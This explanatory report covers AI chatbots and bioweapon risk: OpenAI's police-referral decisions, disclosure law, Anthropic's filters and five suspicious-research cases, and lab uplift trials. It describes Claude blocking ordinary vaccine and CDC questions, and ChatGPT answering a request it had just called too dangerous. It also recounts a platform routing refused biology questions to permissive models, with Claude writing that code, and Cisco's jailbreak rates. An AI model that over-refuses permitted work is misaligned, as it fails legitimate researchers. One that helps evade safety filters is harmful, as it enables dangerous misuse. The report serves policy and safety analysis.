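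The case for reporting was stronger for two people whom OpenAI did report. One was a Brazilian farmer who exchanged messages with ChatGPT for almost two months about what police describe as plans to kill his eight-year-old son. BBC News Mundo's *Peligrosa consulta hecha a Chatgpt provocó que la Policía lo detuviera* (2026) reported that, according to investigators, he had also researched ricin. The other was a former financial analyst in Florida, the subject of Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*.

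| User | Intended victim | Method | Timing | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ricin user | Parents | Instructions for making ricin | None reported | Ban, reportedly no referral |
| Brazilian farmer | Son | Research on poisons; claimed to have offered money to a killer | Before 20 June, according to police | Referral to the FBI |
| Florida analyst | Former girlfriend | Not reported, though he listed places she visited | By the end of the month | Referral |

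Both referred users had given a deadline and described more than a wish. OpenAI's reviewers may have found nothing similar in the ricin conversation. The Brazilian referral also shows that the company was willing to report a user who combined poison with a threat against a relative. OpenAI made that referral in or before June 2026, so it was not responding to the Journal.

A reviewer would need to know much more than the retellings contain to judge whether the ricin user was a credible threat. Sean Zadig, Yahoo's chief information security officer, told the New York Times that research into a threat covers where the user lives, what they have posted before and on other platforms, and whether they seem able to carry it out. Here it would also help to know whether the account had a history of anger at the parents or of trying to shock the chatbot. The threat would be more credible if the user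 had asked about buying materials or avoiding detection, and less credible if there were signs that they were writing a story or testing the safeguards.

The user's age and location would matter too. A 15-year-old who lives with the parents has easy access to them, but may also be more likely to type such a thing in anger. The location determines which police force could check on the family.

None of this information is public, so OpenAI may have had a good reason for its decision. But a stated plan to kill particular people, together with usable instructions, seems enough to call for the deeper investigation OpenAI describes. Under the newer criteria, the company would need some positive sign that the user was not serious, and the absence of a date would not be enough. OpenAI has not said publicly whether it found such a sign.

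### What US law required and allowed

No federal law required OpenAI to report the users, as CybersecAsia and Digi.no noted, although bills in Congress would require developers to report dangerous capabilities and incidents. Federal law does require reports of child sexual exploitation. OpenAI made 126,597 of these to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children between January and June 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*. The legal duty partly explains why that number is so much higher than the roughly 200 referrals OpenAI made in a quarter. Another reason is that software can recognise copies of known abuse images, while a person has to judge whether a threat is serious.

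Privacy law, mainly the Stored Communications Act of 1986, limits what a company may voluntarily disclose. Technology companies generally may not reveal users' private conversations without a judge's permission, legal experts told the New York Times in the article The Star reprinted. One exception is an emergency that threatens death or serious physical injury.

OpenAI's (2026) policy on government requests for user data, which took effect on 1 January, normally requires a warrant before the company gives US police the content of a conversation. The company can disclose the data without one if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury and that the data is necessary to prevent the harm. A similar clause covers its Irish subsidiary, which serves most of Europe, so a user's location in Europe would not by itself have prevented a referral.

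The exception permits disclosure, but no federal rule requires it. A company that discloses without a good-faith belief in an emergency may violate its user's privacy, so a cautious lawyer has a reason to prefer silence in doubtful cases. This would be a reasonable defence for not reporting someone who asked how to make a measles virus resist vaccines and said nothing about using it. It is a weaker defence for not reporting the ricin user, who reportedly described a killing.

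Police can also ask for data in an emergency, but they seldom do. OpenAI received 10 such requests from governments in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to one. It received 28 in the first half of 2026. These figures exclude cases where OpenAI contacted the police on its own initiative. Emergency requests are also little help with users like those in the Journal's report, because police need to know about a person before they can ask for that person's data.

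Congress has not created a duty to warn, but courts may still do so. Families of several Tumbler Ridge victims have sued OpenAI, and the chat records have become important evidence on whether the company had that duty, according to 凤凰网. OpenAI argues that it is not legally responsible for the attacker's crimes. The cases are still in progress.

### Arguments over a duty to report

Tim Marple, who used to work on OpenAI's investigations team and now runs Maiden Labs, a non-profit that studies AI risk, wants the law to require AI companies to report threats. He told the New York Times that the police, rather than company employees, should decide which threats deserve investigation. The requirement would be modeled on the suspicious-activity reports that banks file about transactions that may involve crime. Banks don't have to prove that a customer is laundering money before they file a report.

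An AI company often has information that nobody else has. A poisoner's family may notice nothing, and a shopkeeper who sells one ingredient sees only an ordinary purchase, but the chatbot's developer may have weeks of the poisoner's questions and the reason for them. Marple argued that a real threat is in some ways easier to recognise in a chatbot conversation than in a short, cryptic search query.

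A ban can also stop the company from seeing what a user does without removing the danger. The Tumbler Ridge attacker was back on ChatGPT within two days. Others may switch to a rival's chatbot or, as Pearl suggested, to a freely downloadable model altered so that it no longer refuses requests, and no reviewer would see what they asked next.

Marple also pointed to a conflict of interest, since reporting a user can force OpenAI to hand over evidence that its own product made a threat worse. The conflict is especially strong in the cases the Journal found, because a referral would have shown the police the chatbot's detailed answers as well as the user's questions. Nothing in the retellings shows that this influenced OpenAI's decisions. But silence in these cases also protects the company's reputation, which is a reason to let someone else check its judgement.

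The main practical objection to reporting more users is the number of false alarms. The Star reported that 800 million people use ChatGPT each week. If OpenAI wrongly reported one in 100,000 of them as dangerous, the police would receive 8,000 false reports a week, compared with the roughly 15 referrals a week OpenAI made in the third quarter of 2026. Mike German, a former FBI agent and civil liberties advocate, warned that more reports could overwhelm the police, who can do little with information that is not "timely, relevant and actionable".

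Some of those reports would concern people who had done nothing wrong. Marple acknowledged that novelists, people indulging in fantasy and researchers testing chatbots can produce convincing threats. Virologists and students also have innocent reasons to ask about pathogens. OpenAI told the New York Times that it worried about reporting incidents that came to nothing, because a police interrogation can be distressing.

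The Brazilian case shows how serious the consequences of a report to the police can be when the facts remain unclear. The farmer spent 54 days in custody before his release in August, and BBC News Mundo reported in September that prosecutors had not charged him. A police chief said officers had corroborated everything OpenAI provided, but investigators were still waiting for forensic results on items they had seized. The farmer's lawyer maintains that his client was talking nonsense to a chatbot. OpenAI's report may have saved a child's life, or it may have led the police to detain an innocent man for almost two months.

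Chat records can also mislead investigators. According to Rijo, the lawyer complained that OpenAI had supplied the farmer's messages but not ChatGPT's replies. Experts consulted for *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* (Diniz, 2026) stressed the need to examine the whole conversation. A threat may look different if the chatbot suggested the subject or was playing a character at the user's request. Any duty to report would therefore work better if companies had to send the full exchange, even when it embarrassed them.

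Zadig's objection is constitutional. The Fourth Amendment protects people in the United States from unreasonable searches by the government, but does not normally restrict a private company that checks its own service. If the law forced companies to search on the government's behalf, a court might treat them as government agents and their checks as unconstitutional searches, so Zadig thought a mandate could make matters worse. A law that required companies to report only what they had already found would be less likely to raise this problem, though companies might respond by looking less.

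Zadig does not oppose reporting itself, and told the New York Times that a company that learns of a threat has an ethical obligation to act, even if the user turns out not to have meant it. So Marple and Zadig disagree mainly about whether the law should require reporting. Both would probably find OpenAI's silence about the ricin user hard to accept without further explanation.

*Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), an article on the University of Minnesota's law journal site, proposes a narrower duty. Companies would have to report clear threats, and an independent expert body would review difficult cases. The article acknowledges that mandatory reporting might not have resolved a case like Tumbler Ridge, where the threat was not necessarily clear, so it adds the expert body. Under such a law, OpenAI would probably have had to report the ricin user or send the conversation to the experts.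 It could still have lawfully said nothing about people who asked for dangerous instructions but never mentioned hurting anyone.

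## What Anthropic, Google and other developers said and did

The Journal's report was mainly about OpenAI but also covered four other developers. It used Anthropic's Claude as its example of a chatbot that refuses too much. Google's Gemini was among the chatbots whose safeguards researchers had bypassed. In The Next Web's account, Amazon and xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, appear only in test results from Cisco, which sells network equipment and security software. CybersecAsia noted that it was unclear whether the users behind the attempts reported at other firms meant harm or were testing the systems.

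The Next Web, CybersecAsia and Digi.no quote no reply to the Journal from Anthropic, Google, Amazon or xAI, though the companies may have given the newspaper statements that these outlets did not report. Anthropic and Google have addressed the subject elsewhere, mainly in reply to a New York Times investigation in April 2026 and in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on 10 September 2026. This coverage includes no statement on biological weapons from Amazon or xAI and reports no change to either company's safeguards.

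### The Cisco results

Cisco tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI and found that none fully resisted attack. Attack success rates ranged from 8 per cent for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite to 88 per cent for one version of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast.

Cisco's May 2026 summary concerns harmful requests in general. It lists hate speech, profanity and specialised advice among the main areas of weakness, and does not mention biology. It does not support The Next Web's headline about "bioweapon queries", which included the 88 per cent and suggested that Grok helped with biological weapons almost nine times out of ten.

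According to The Next Web, the Journal reported that Cisco's researchers had obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The biological requests may have been part of Cisco's larger test, or the researchers may have tried them separately. Cisco's summary gives no separate rate for them, and the general rate is a poor substitute. Some developers guard biology with extra filters, so a model that a user can persuade to swear may still refuse to discuss a virus. A model may also answer biological requests more readily than others, because a politely worded scientific question can look more innocent than a request for hate speech.

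Cisco has a commercial interest in the result because it sells a product for protecting AI systems. In the same summary, it argued that companies need protection outside the model. None of the five developers immediately responded to Cybersecurity Dive's questions about the study.

### Replies to the New York Times in April

The New York Times investigation, which The Star reprinted, presented developers with more than a dozen conversations between scientists and chatbots. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all said the chats did not contain enough detail to allow someone to cause harm, and each company added its own arguments.

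A Google spokesperson said that Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had used an earlier version of Gemini, and that the company's biology experts had found the information in his chats to be public and harmless. The spokesperson also said that Google's newest models would no longer answer the "more serious" questions in the investigation. Another scientist had asked one of these questions, about how to make a virus that once caused a pandemic, and Google's Deep Research tool had replied with 8,000 words. The scientist thought the answer was partly wrong but could still have significantly helped someone with bad intentions.

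If that answer was as harmless as Google maintained, it is unclear why the newer models should refuse to give it. Google may have become more cautious, which would be reasonable when its own experts and outside scientists disagree. But Google's reply is convincing only if the newer models are safer, and the Times cited a recent report that found Google's latest model worse than other leading chatbots at refusing high-risk biological prompts.

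OpenAI said that one of the examples did not "meaningfully increase someone's ability to cause real-world harm". In that exchange, ChatGPT told Esvelt that the answer would be too easy to misuse, then carried out a version of the task anyway. OpenAI may be right that the result would help little in causing harm, but the refusal was still unreliable, because the model answered a request it had just classed as too dangerous. OpenAI's statement addressed this example, not every transcript the Times had collected.

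The Times also asked about a doctor whom police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested in August 2025 and accused of trying to extract ricin for an attack on behalf of the Islamic State group. A lead investigator told the newspaper that the doctor had sought advice from ChatGPT and from Google's AI-powered search. OpenAI replied that, judging by public reports, the doctor had looked for information already available online. Google said it did not know enough to comment.

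Replying for Anthropic, safety leader Alexandra Sanderford disagreed with Esvelt that a biologist could fairly easily adapt a toxin recipe from Claude for use against people. Sanderford distinguished "plausible-sounding text" from what a person would need to act, but acknowledged that AI posed risks and said Anthropic had set its refusal thresholds for biology aggressively, "accepting some over-refusal out of an abundance of caution".

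Outsiders can check Google's claim about its newer models by asking those models the same questions. The claims about harm are harder to check, because Google's experts and the outside specialists whom the Times consulted both relied on reading transcripts and reached different conclusions.

David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, tested an unreleased chatbot under a confidentiality agreement that bars naming the company behind it. The company added some safeguards after Relman's warning, but Relman considered them insufficient. Esvelt, who has advised both Anthropic and OpenAI, said Anthropic had adjusted Claude's filters to refuse discussion of a particular threat to agriculture. Esvelt worries that companies cannot fix dangers no expert has pointed out to them.

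Google returned to the subject in July, nine days before the Journal's report. Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) described a new biosecurity effort by the company, whose AlphaFold model predicts protein structures and has made it one of the most important AI developers in biology. Owen Larter, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, told Axios that the leading developers were "in agreement" on the need for rigorous testing before release, and hoped that the Trump administration would produce a lasting framework for it. The laboratory's head, Demis Hassabis, had proposed that week that the industry fund a regulatory system run by technical experts and answerable to the US government. These proposals concern future oversight and don't show how well Gemini handled dangerous questions at the time.

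### Claude's refusals during the hantavirus outbreak

In the spring of 2026, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) responded to an outbreak of hantavirus, a dangerous infection that people usually catch from rodents, on the cruise ship M/V Hondius. The outbreak is well documented, and CDC (2026) announced on 24 June that its response was over after 42 days of monitoring. The evidence that Claude hindered the agency is weaker. It comes from the Journal's report, as relayed by Digi.no and The Next Web. Neither outlet names a CDC official, says how many questions Claude refused, or reports whether the refusals delayed the work.

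Another example from the same period suggests that the refusals over the word "pathogen" came from a broader filter than a simple list of banned words. In *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk*, a forum user called pell reported asking Claude how it would develop a hantavirus vaccine. The question did not include the word "pathogen", but Claude Opus 4.7, then one of Anthropic's newer models, did not answer it. The user instead saw a notice that the model's extra safety measures "occasionally pause normal, safe chats", with an offer to continue with an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. This is one person's post, but it makes the Journal's account more believable, since a filter that stops a general question about vaccines could easily stop an epidemiologist's question too.

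As the notice shows, Anthropic uses an automated filter, which it calls a classifier, to check conversations for dangerous biology. If the filter flags a chat, the stronger model stops and the user can put the question to a weaker one. When the Times received the same offer in April, Sanderford said it was intentional, because older models were less likely to provide harmful information.

Anthropic gave a fuller explanation in September, saying its tests had clearly shown that its 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, were well below the level needed to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. Those models therefore had less strict safeguards, aimed mostly at keeping novices from recreating known weapons. The company could no longer give the same assurance about its newest models, so it released them, and Claude Fable 5 in particular, with restrictions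 on a wide range of dual-use questions.

For a legitimate researcher, this is better than a flat refusal. A student who wants an overview of vaccine development may hardly notice the difference between the two models. But an agency has good reason to want the best analysis available during an outbreak, and the filter blocks it because of the subject of the question, even when the person asking is legitimate.

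The approach also depends on the weaker model being harmless. When the Times followed Claude's suggestion and switched to an older version, that model described in detail the conditions under which a microbe could destroy thousands of acres of an important crop. Anthropic could answer that knowing those conditions is far from being able to cause the destruction. That argument is weaker for simple poisons, which even a less capable model might describe well enough to help someone cause harm.

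Anthropic concluded in September that it could safely offer its most advanced biological capabilities only through "trusted user programs", because a filter that reads only the conversation cannot tell a CDC epidemiologist from someone pretending to be one. These programs would use account and institutional information to verify that a user is legitimate, and Anthropic would keep enough data to notice misuse. In November, Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which put a version of this into practice. The two are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to the public, while biomedical research organisations have to apply for Mythos.

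Esvelt had likewise said in April that the industry should withhold more biological information from the public and share it only with approved users. OpenAI had also planned separate access for vetted life scientists when it released GPT-5. Such programmes would reduce over-refusal for large, well-known institutions if they enrol before an emergency. They would be less helpful to students, independent researchers and small laboratories in poor countries, who may have equally good reasons for asking but less evidence to show an AI company.

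### Anthropic's five cases of suspicious research

Anthropic's September report is 154 pages long, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, and mostly covers other kinds of misuse, such as hacking, surveillance and fraud. Its biology chapter describes five cases, most of which Anthropic discovered or acted on in May, two months before the Journal's report. The company wrote that, to its knowledge, no private company had published evidence of this kind before.

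Unlike the users the Journal described, these users were working scientists, some of them on state-supported programmes, and none is known to have threatened anyone. The cases therefore show how Anthropic handles experts whose research could be either useful or dangerous, but they reveal little about how often ordinary people ask Claude for poisons.

In May 2026 Anthropic's filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research, which alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties. The research aimed to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Mosquitoes carry the virus, which can cause weeks or months of severe pain. The application suggested that civilian scientists would do the work at a military research institute. The combination of civilian scientists and a military institute led Anthropic to investigate, even though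 the filter had blocked every exchange.

Investigators found that the request came through a platform that gave AI model access to dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its service. Many were virologists, with links to civilian and military institutions. The platform's developers had built a fallback that sent a competitor's model the questions Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to shut down the networks that hid the users' location, but the operator returned within days.

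The developers then changed the platform to send sensitive biology questions to more permissive models from the start. Claude wrote much of the code because the developers presented the change as a way to reduce over-refusal. The chikungunya research also continued, and Claude helped edit its results. Anthropic took the existence of results as a sign that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal. It wrote in September that it was still banning related accounts as it found them.

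The second case, also from May, involved a researcher outside the United States who studied how highly dangerous bird flu adapts to mammals and causes severe disease beyond the lungs. About half of people with confirmed infections from related viruses have died, though these viruses do not yet spread efficiently between people. The research could help health agencies recognise a natural pandemic strain early, but it could also help someone create a pandemic strain. Anthropic thought the researcher's plan was at a very early stage but that the group probably had physical samples of the virus.

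Over several weeks, the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with two of Anthropic's weakest Claude models, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic said its filters had confined the work to those models, and estimated that the uplift was limited and mainly "clerical". But it also wrote that Claude had helped plan studies, interpret experiments and decide which to do first, which is more than clerical work. Both descriptions could be fair if the help was broad but not very good. Anthropic is judging its own product, and it withheld many of the details that outsiders would need to check its estimate.

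**Orthopoxviruses.** In the third case, a reseller gave more than a dozen unrelated customers access to Claude through one account. One of them used Opus 5, a much stronger model, to draft a complete grant application in about an hour, including its central hypothesis and experimental design. The application came from a state-associated laboratory and concerned orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox and mpox. Its stated purpose was to weaken a virus by removing a gene that helps it evade the immune system. Knowing what such a gene does is equally useful to someone who wants to preserve or strengthen its effect. The filter did not intervene because the application focused on weakening the virus.

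**Venoms and toxins.** The last two cases involved poisons made by living things. One researcher used Claude to build a catalogue of animal venoms and a system for designing new molecules based on them. The stated goal was to find painkillers, antidepressants and other medicines, but the catalogue also included molecules that cause paralysis. Another researcher redesigned various toxins for a national research programme and asked Claude to describe a bacterial toxin and some viral proteins only vaguely in quarterly progress reports.

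Anthropic's filter let most of this work through, and the company wrote that this was intentional. The filter is meant to stop novices from getting help with known biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe, but these researchers were experts working on new compounds. OpenAI's strictest biology rules for GPT-5 had left a similar gap for toxins.

News coverage made the filters sound more successful than they were. *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (Volz) and *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips) both use the word "blocked", which is accurate for the original chikungunya request. In the bird flu case, the filters kept the researcher away from the stronger models. In the other three cases, Claude did much of what the users asked before Anthropic banned them.

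### Why the researchers' intent stayed uncertain

Anthropic did not claim that any of the five had meant to cause harm. The same experiment can be a step toward a vaccine or a weapon, and a grant application would describe the benefits in either case. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Volz that nobody announces a wish to build a biological weapon "in a comic book kind of way". Klein said the company did not know whether the chikungunya research was meant for a weapon, but that gain-of-function work at a military institution was concerning.

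Even the scientists may not know what their work is for. Anthropic gave the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive science because nobody had told them the programme's real aim. If they had used a chatbot, a company reading only their conversations would have had little chance of discovering that aim.

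Anthropic also argued that people who openly state a violent purpose are often not very sophisticated, because capable ones hide it. This may well be true of state programmes, but it is no reason to ignore open threats, since the ChatGPT user who asked about ricin would not have needed much sophistication to poison two parents.

The researchers' secrecy is weaker evidence of weapons work than it may seem. According to an NBC News report quoted by Common Dreams, Anthropic suspected in each of the five cases that the researchers had ties to a government or military in a country it had banned, had deliberately tried to hide their identity and location, or both. But anyone in a banned country has to hide their location to use Claude, whether they are working on a weapon or a cancer drug. The vague progress reports in the toxin case are more suspicious because the location rules do not explain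 them, although the researchers may have wanted to protect unpublished results.

Andrew Weber, one of the outside experts who reviewed the findings before publication, went further than Anthropic and called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. Weber is a former assistant secretary of defense who now works at the Council on Strategic Risks, a security research group. Anthropic's published evidence supports "state-sponsored" in several cases but does not establish that the researchers were developing weapons. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly led the CDC in 2025, told Volz that the report supported fears about "bad actors" using AI covertly. Her comment also assumes more about the researchers' motives than Anthropic did.

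Anthropic looked at 30 days of use by institutions linked to hostile states and found roughly 35 research efforts in total. It described most as ordinary civilian science and only some as having notable dual-use potential. McPhillips exaggerated in a different way by writing that Anthropic had identified about 35 efforts with potentially concerning activity.

### Bans and the sharing of information

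Anthropic could not establish intent, so it relied partly on its location rules, banning the accounts in both toxin cases for using Claude from regions where the company does not allow it. This did not require proof that anyone was making a weapon, but it also means the bans give little indication of which biology research Anthropic prohibits. A scientist doing the same toxin research in France or Brazil would not have broken the location rules, and the filter would have let most of the work through.

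Anthropic wrote that it had shared its findings on the chikungunya platform with "affected AI labs and government authorities". Telling other labs made sense because the platform was sending questions that Claude had rejected to a competitor. Anthropic did not say which authorities it had told or what they did with the information. It also did not report sharing findings specifically about the other four cases. In the introduction to the whole report, it wrote only that it passed intelligence to authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". Fox Business went beyond what Anthropic wrote by describing the sharing as if it applied to all five cases.

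Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries because the scientists might be innocent and exposure could harm them. They may have done nothing worse than evade a location rule. But withholding the names prevents other biologists from judging whether the work was as worrying as Anthropic thought.

Anthropic told government authorities about researchers who had threatened nobody, while OpenAI reportedly did not tell the police about any of the users in the Journal's report. The two decisions involved different risks. Information about a foreign military institute can be useful to a government even if nobody has committed a crime, and passing it on does not send police officers to a particular person's home. Anthropic's cases do not show how it would have handled the ricin user, although it wrote that it would report malicious users to the relevant authorities in a simpler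 world where they stated their purpose openly.

### Requests that pass from one company to another

In the chikungunya case, Claude's filter worked, but the platform could send the same question to another company's model. That company might not have known that Claude had already refused it, which is a good argument for sharing such findings quickly. It also means that a strict developer may push some users toward less cautious competitors without stopping their research.

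Anthropic also accused Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, of secretly forwarding its customers' questions to Claude and showing them Claude's answers as if Kimi had written them. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests in one ten-day period, which Moonshot had sent through a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Moonshot declined to comment to CNN, McPhillips reported. Anthropic did not say that any of these questions concerned biological weapons. If one had, Anthropic could have banned the fraudulent account that sent it, but might have been unable to identify the person who asked.

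According to Anthropic, Moonshot also saved some of the answers to train its own models. Anthropic's research suggests that training on another model's answers can pass on dangerous biological abilities even when the copied conversations contain little biology, because the new model picks up general reasoning skills. The safeguards do not carry over, so the new model will refuse dangerous questions only if its developer trains it to refuse them or adds filters. Anthropic has a commercial reason to oppose the copying of its models, but the safety concern does not depend on that.

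## What biosecurity researchers and controlled trials say about the danger

Developers often defend a chatbot's answer by saying it would not help anyone cause harm. Researchers disagree about whether this is true, and some have run experiments to test it. Very few of them seem to have commented publicly on the Journal's report.

The closest to a direct comment came from Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, whose remarks appeared in an account of the Journal's article. Chaudhry feared that a chatbot could help someone who already knows some biology to plan a crime and obtain materials, or help a terrorist group with specialists and money to work out why an experiment failed and do better the next time. OpenAI's employees had a different case in mind, a beginner following a recipe, when they said a high-school student could follow some of the answers.

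Pearl, a journalist rather than a biosecurity researcher, was more sceptical, and thought reliable books were probably more dangerous than AI models for now. Pearl cited a report that members of the militant group Boko Haram had asked a chatbot how to modify motorcycles for jumping, then used them in an attack. Pearl thought a good book on off-road riding would probably have helped them too, but worried that the abilities of today's leading models could appear in cheap, uncensored ones in perhaps two years.

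Other researchers were divided over the danger, but they were reacting to different events, so their views don't show what the field made of the Journal's findings. The scientists quoted in Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* were discussing conversations that the New York Times had collected by April. In September, the physician Céline Gounder was "very, very worried", in the words of a heading in *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026), about Anthropic's five cases. That same month, *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, reported that quite a few scientists consider current protections sufficient.

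### Whether accurate answers give uplift

Uplift depends on what a person could have done without the model. Even if chatbots only repeat what is already in print, they can give a lot of uplift to someone who would never have found the right paper or noticed a mistake in their own plan.

Much of the disagreement is about whether would-be attackers mostly lack information or laboratory skill. A clear explanation removes a real barrier if they lack information, but if they lack skill, even a perfect explanation leaves most of the barrier in place.

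Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert who used to work at a top-security US laboratory, said that experienced actors often struggle less with making a virus than with "turning it into a weapon", according to Ynetnews. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security described some attack ideas from chatbots as "remarkably creative and realistic". If they are right, a chatbot could help a skilled attacker without teaching any laboratory technique.

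### The argument from tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practising or watching others and that is hard to convey in writing. In a biology laboratory, it includes keeping samples free of contamination and recognising unhealthy cells by sight. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, compared viruses to complex machines and asked whether "a do-it-yourself person could disassemble a Swiss watch and then reassemble it". An amateur with a complete diagram of the watch would still lack a watchmaker's manual skill.

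This argument concerns amateurs. Palacios also thought AI could become far more dangerous when used by people with technical expertise, who already have the practical skill and may lack only a particular piece of knowledge.

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued that tacit knowledge is a weaker barrier than many safety assessments assume. They examined the case of a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb, as well as past efforts to write down the steps for producing contagious viruses. From these cases they identified what a technical project needs to succeed, and argued that AI models can put much of it into words.

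Brent and McKelvey then questioned three models from 2024: Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They judged that the models gave accurate guidance for producing live poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and concluded that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons.

The bomb is good evidence that a determined person can master difficult practical work. But making it involved chemistry and did not require keeping cells alive for weeks, so it may be better evidence about poisons than about viruses. The poliovirus test shows that a model can describe more of the work than Palacios's comparison suggests. However, the RAND researchers assessed the guidance as text and do not report that a beginner tried to follow it, so the test does not fully support their conclusion.

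### The largest laboratory trial

Settling the dispute requires testing beginners in a laboratory. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes an early test at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, where employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein fragment. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that such studies had involved ten people at most, and they then ran a much larger one.

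Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people, most of them undergraduates, who had no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Half came from biological fields. All received four hours of training in using AI models. They then randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, while the other 76 had only the internet. The models' safety classifiers were off, so those filters could not have caused a poor result.

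Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could spend 156 hours in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Each task came with a goal but no instructions, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The virus was a harmless stand-in that cannot multiply by itself and that is generally considered simpler to build than influenza, as the research group behind the trial explained in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

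The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant. Almost everyone failed, even though they had a professional laboratory and did not need to hide their work from the police.

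The secondary results were more favourable to AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7 and 62.5 per cent, a significant difference. The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier on average. The cell-growing result is the trial's strongest sign of uplift, but the significant comparison excludes people who dropped out and is one of many, so it could be due to chance.

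People with AI also tended to get further before they failed, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. After the trial, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling.

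The chat records help explain the results. The models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA they often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials, mistakes an expert might have spotted. The AI group placed its first orders sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to order the right things.

Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which fits the argument from tacit knowledge, since a video can show what a technique looks like. Over the course of the trial, people with access to the models came to see them as less helpful, while people without access became more convinced that the models would have helped.

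#### What the trial could have missed

The low success rates made it hard for the trial to detect even a large effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the researchers would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of finding a significant difference. They had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. Subject experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, had expected 12 and 27 per cent. Both forecasts overestimated how well beginners would do and how much AI would help them.

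Participants had easier work than a real attacker would, because they did not have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project. The trial therefore did not measure whether AI helps with planning and obtaining materials, two of Chaudhry's main concerns. A real attacker might also have more than eight weeks and be more determined than a paid volunteer.

The models participants used also limit the trial's findings. Participants received GPT-5, the model The Decoder focused on in its summary of the Journal's report, only on 7 August, when the trial had just over two weeks left. The results therefore provide little evidence about GPT-5 and no direct evidence about the much stronger models of 2026. Hong and colleagues cautioned against using their findings as an estimate of the worst case. They noted that newer biology tools make fewer errors with genetic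 sequences, and that such errors had been one of the main obstacles for their participants.

Laboratory skill is also only one factor in the risk of an attack. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters what a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial would mean. They associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The hypothetical uplift is well above the range Hong and colleagues thought plausible for the 2025 models.

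### Trials on paper and on computers

AI has helped people more in studies without laboratory work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares the main trials with human participants since 2023, including these:

| Participants | Type of study | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 15 teams (2024) | Simulated attackers with the web, some also with a model | No significant uplift |
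| 30 experts (2024) | Anthropic's trial of Claude 3 on several kinds of weapons | No significant uplift |
| 8 people (2025) | Anthropic's laboratory trial | No evidence of uplift |
| Groups of 8 to 10 (2025) | Anthropic's trial on planning how to acquire a biological weapon | 2.53 times the control result with Claude Opus 4; 1.70 times with Sonnet 4 |
| 57 novices (2026) | Biology tasks on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate |

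Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) is the source for the size of the groups in Anthropic's planning trial. Participants had up to two days to write their plans. Some had basic internet resources, and others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the results. The institute credited none of the other six developers it examined with a human uplift trial. It presumably counted only recent models, since OpenAI had run its own experiment in early 2024 and found small gains that could have been due to chance.

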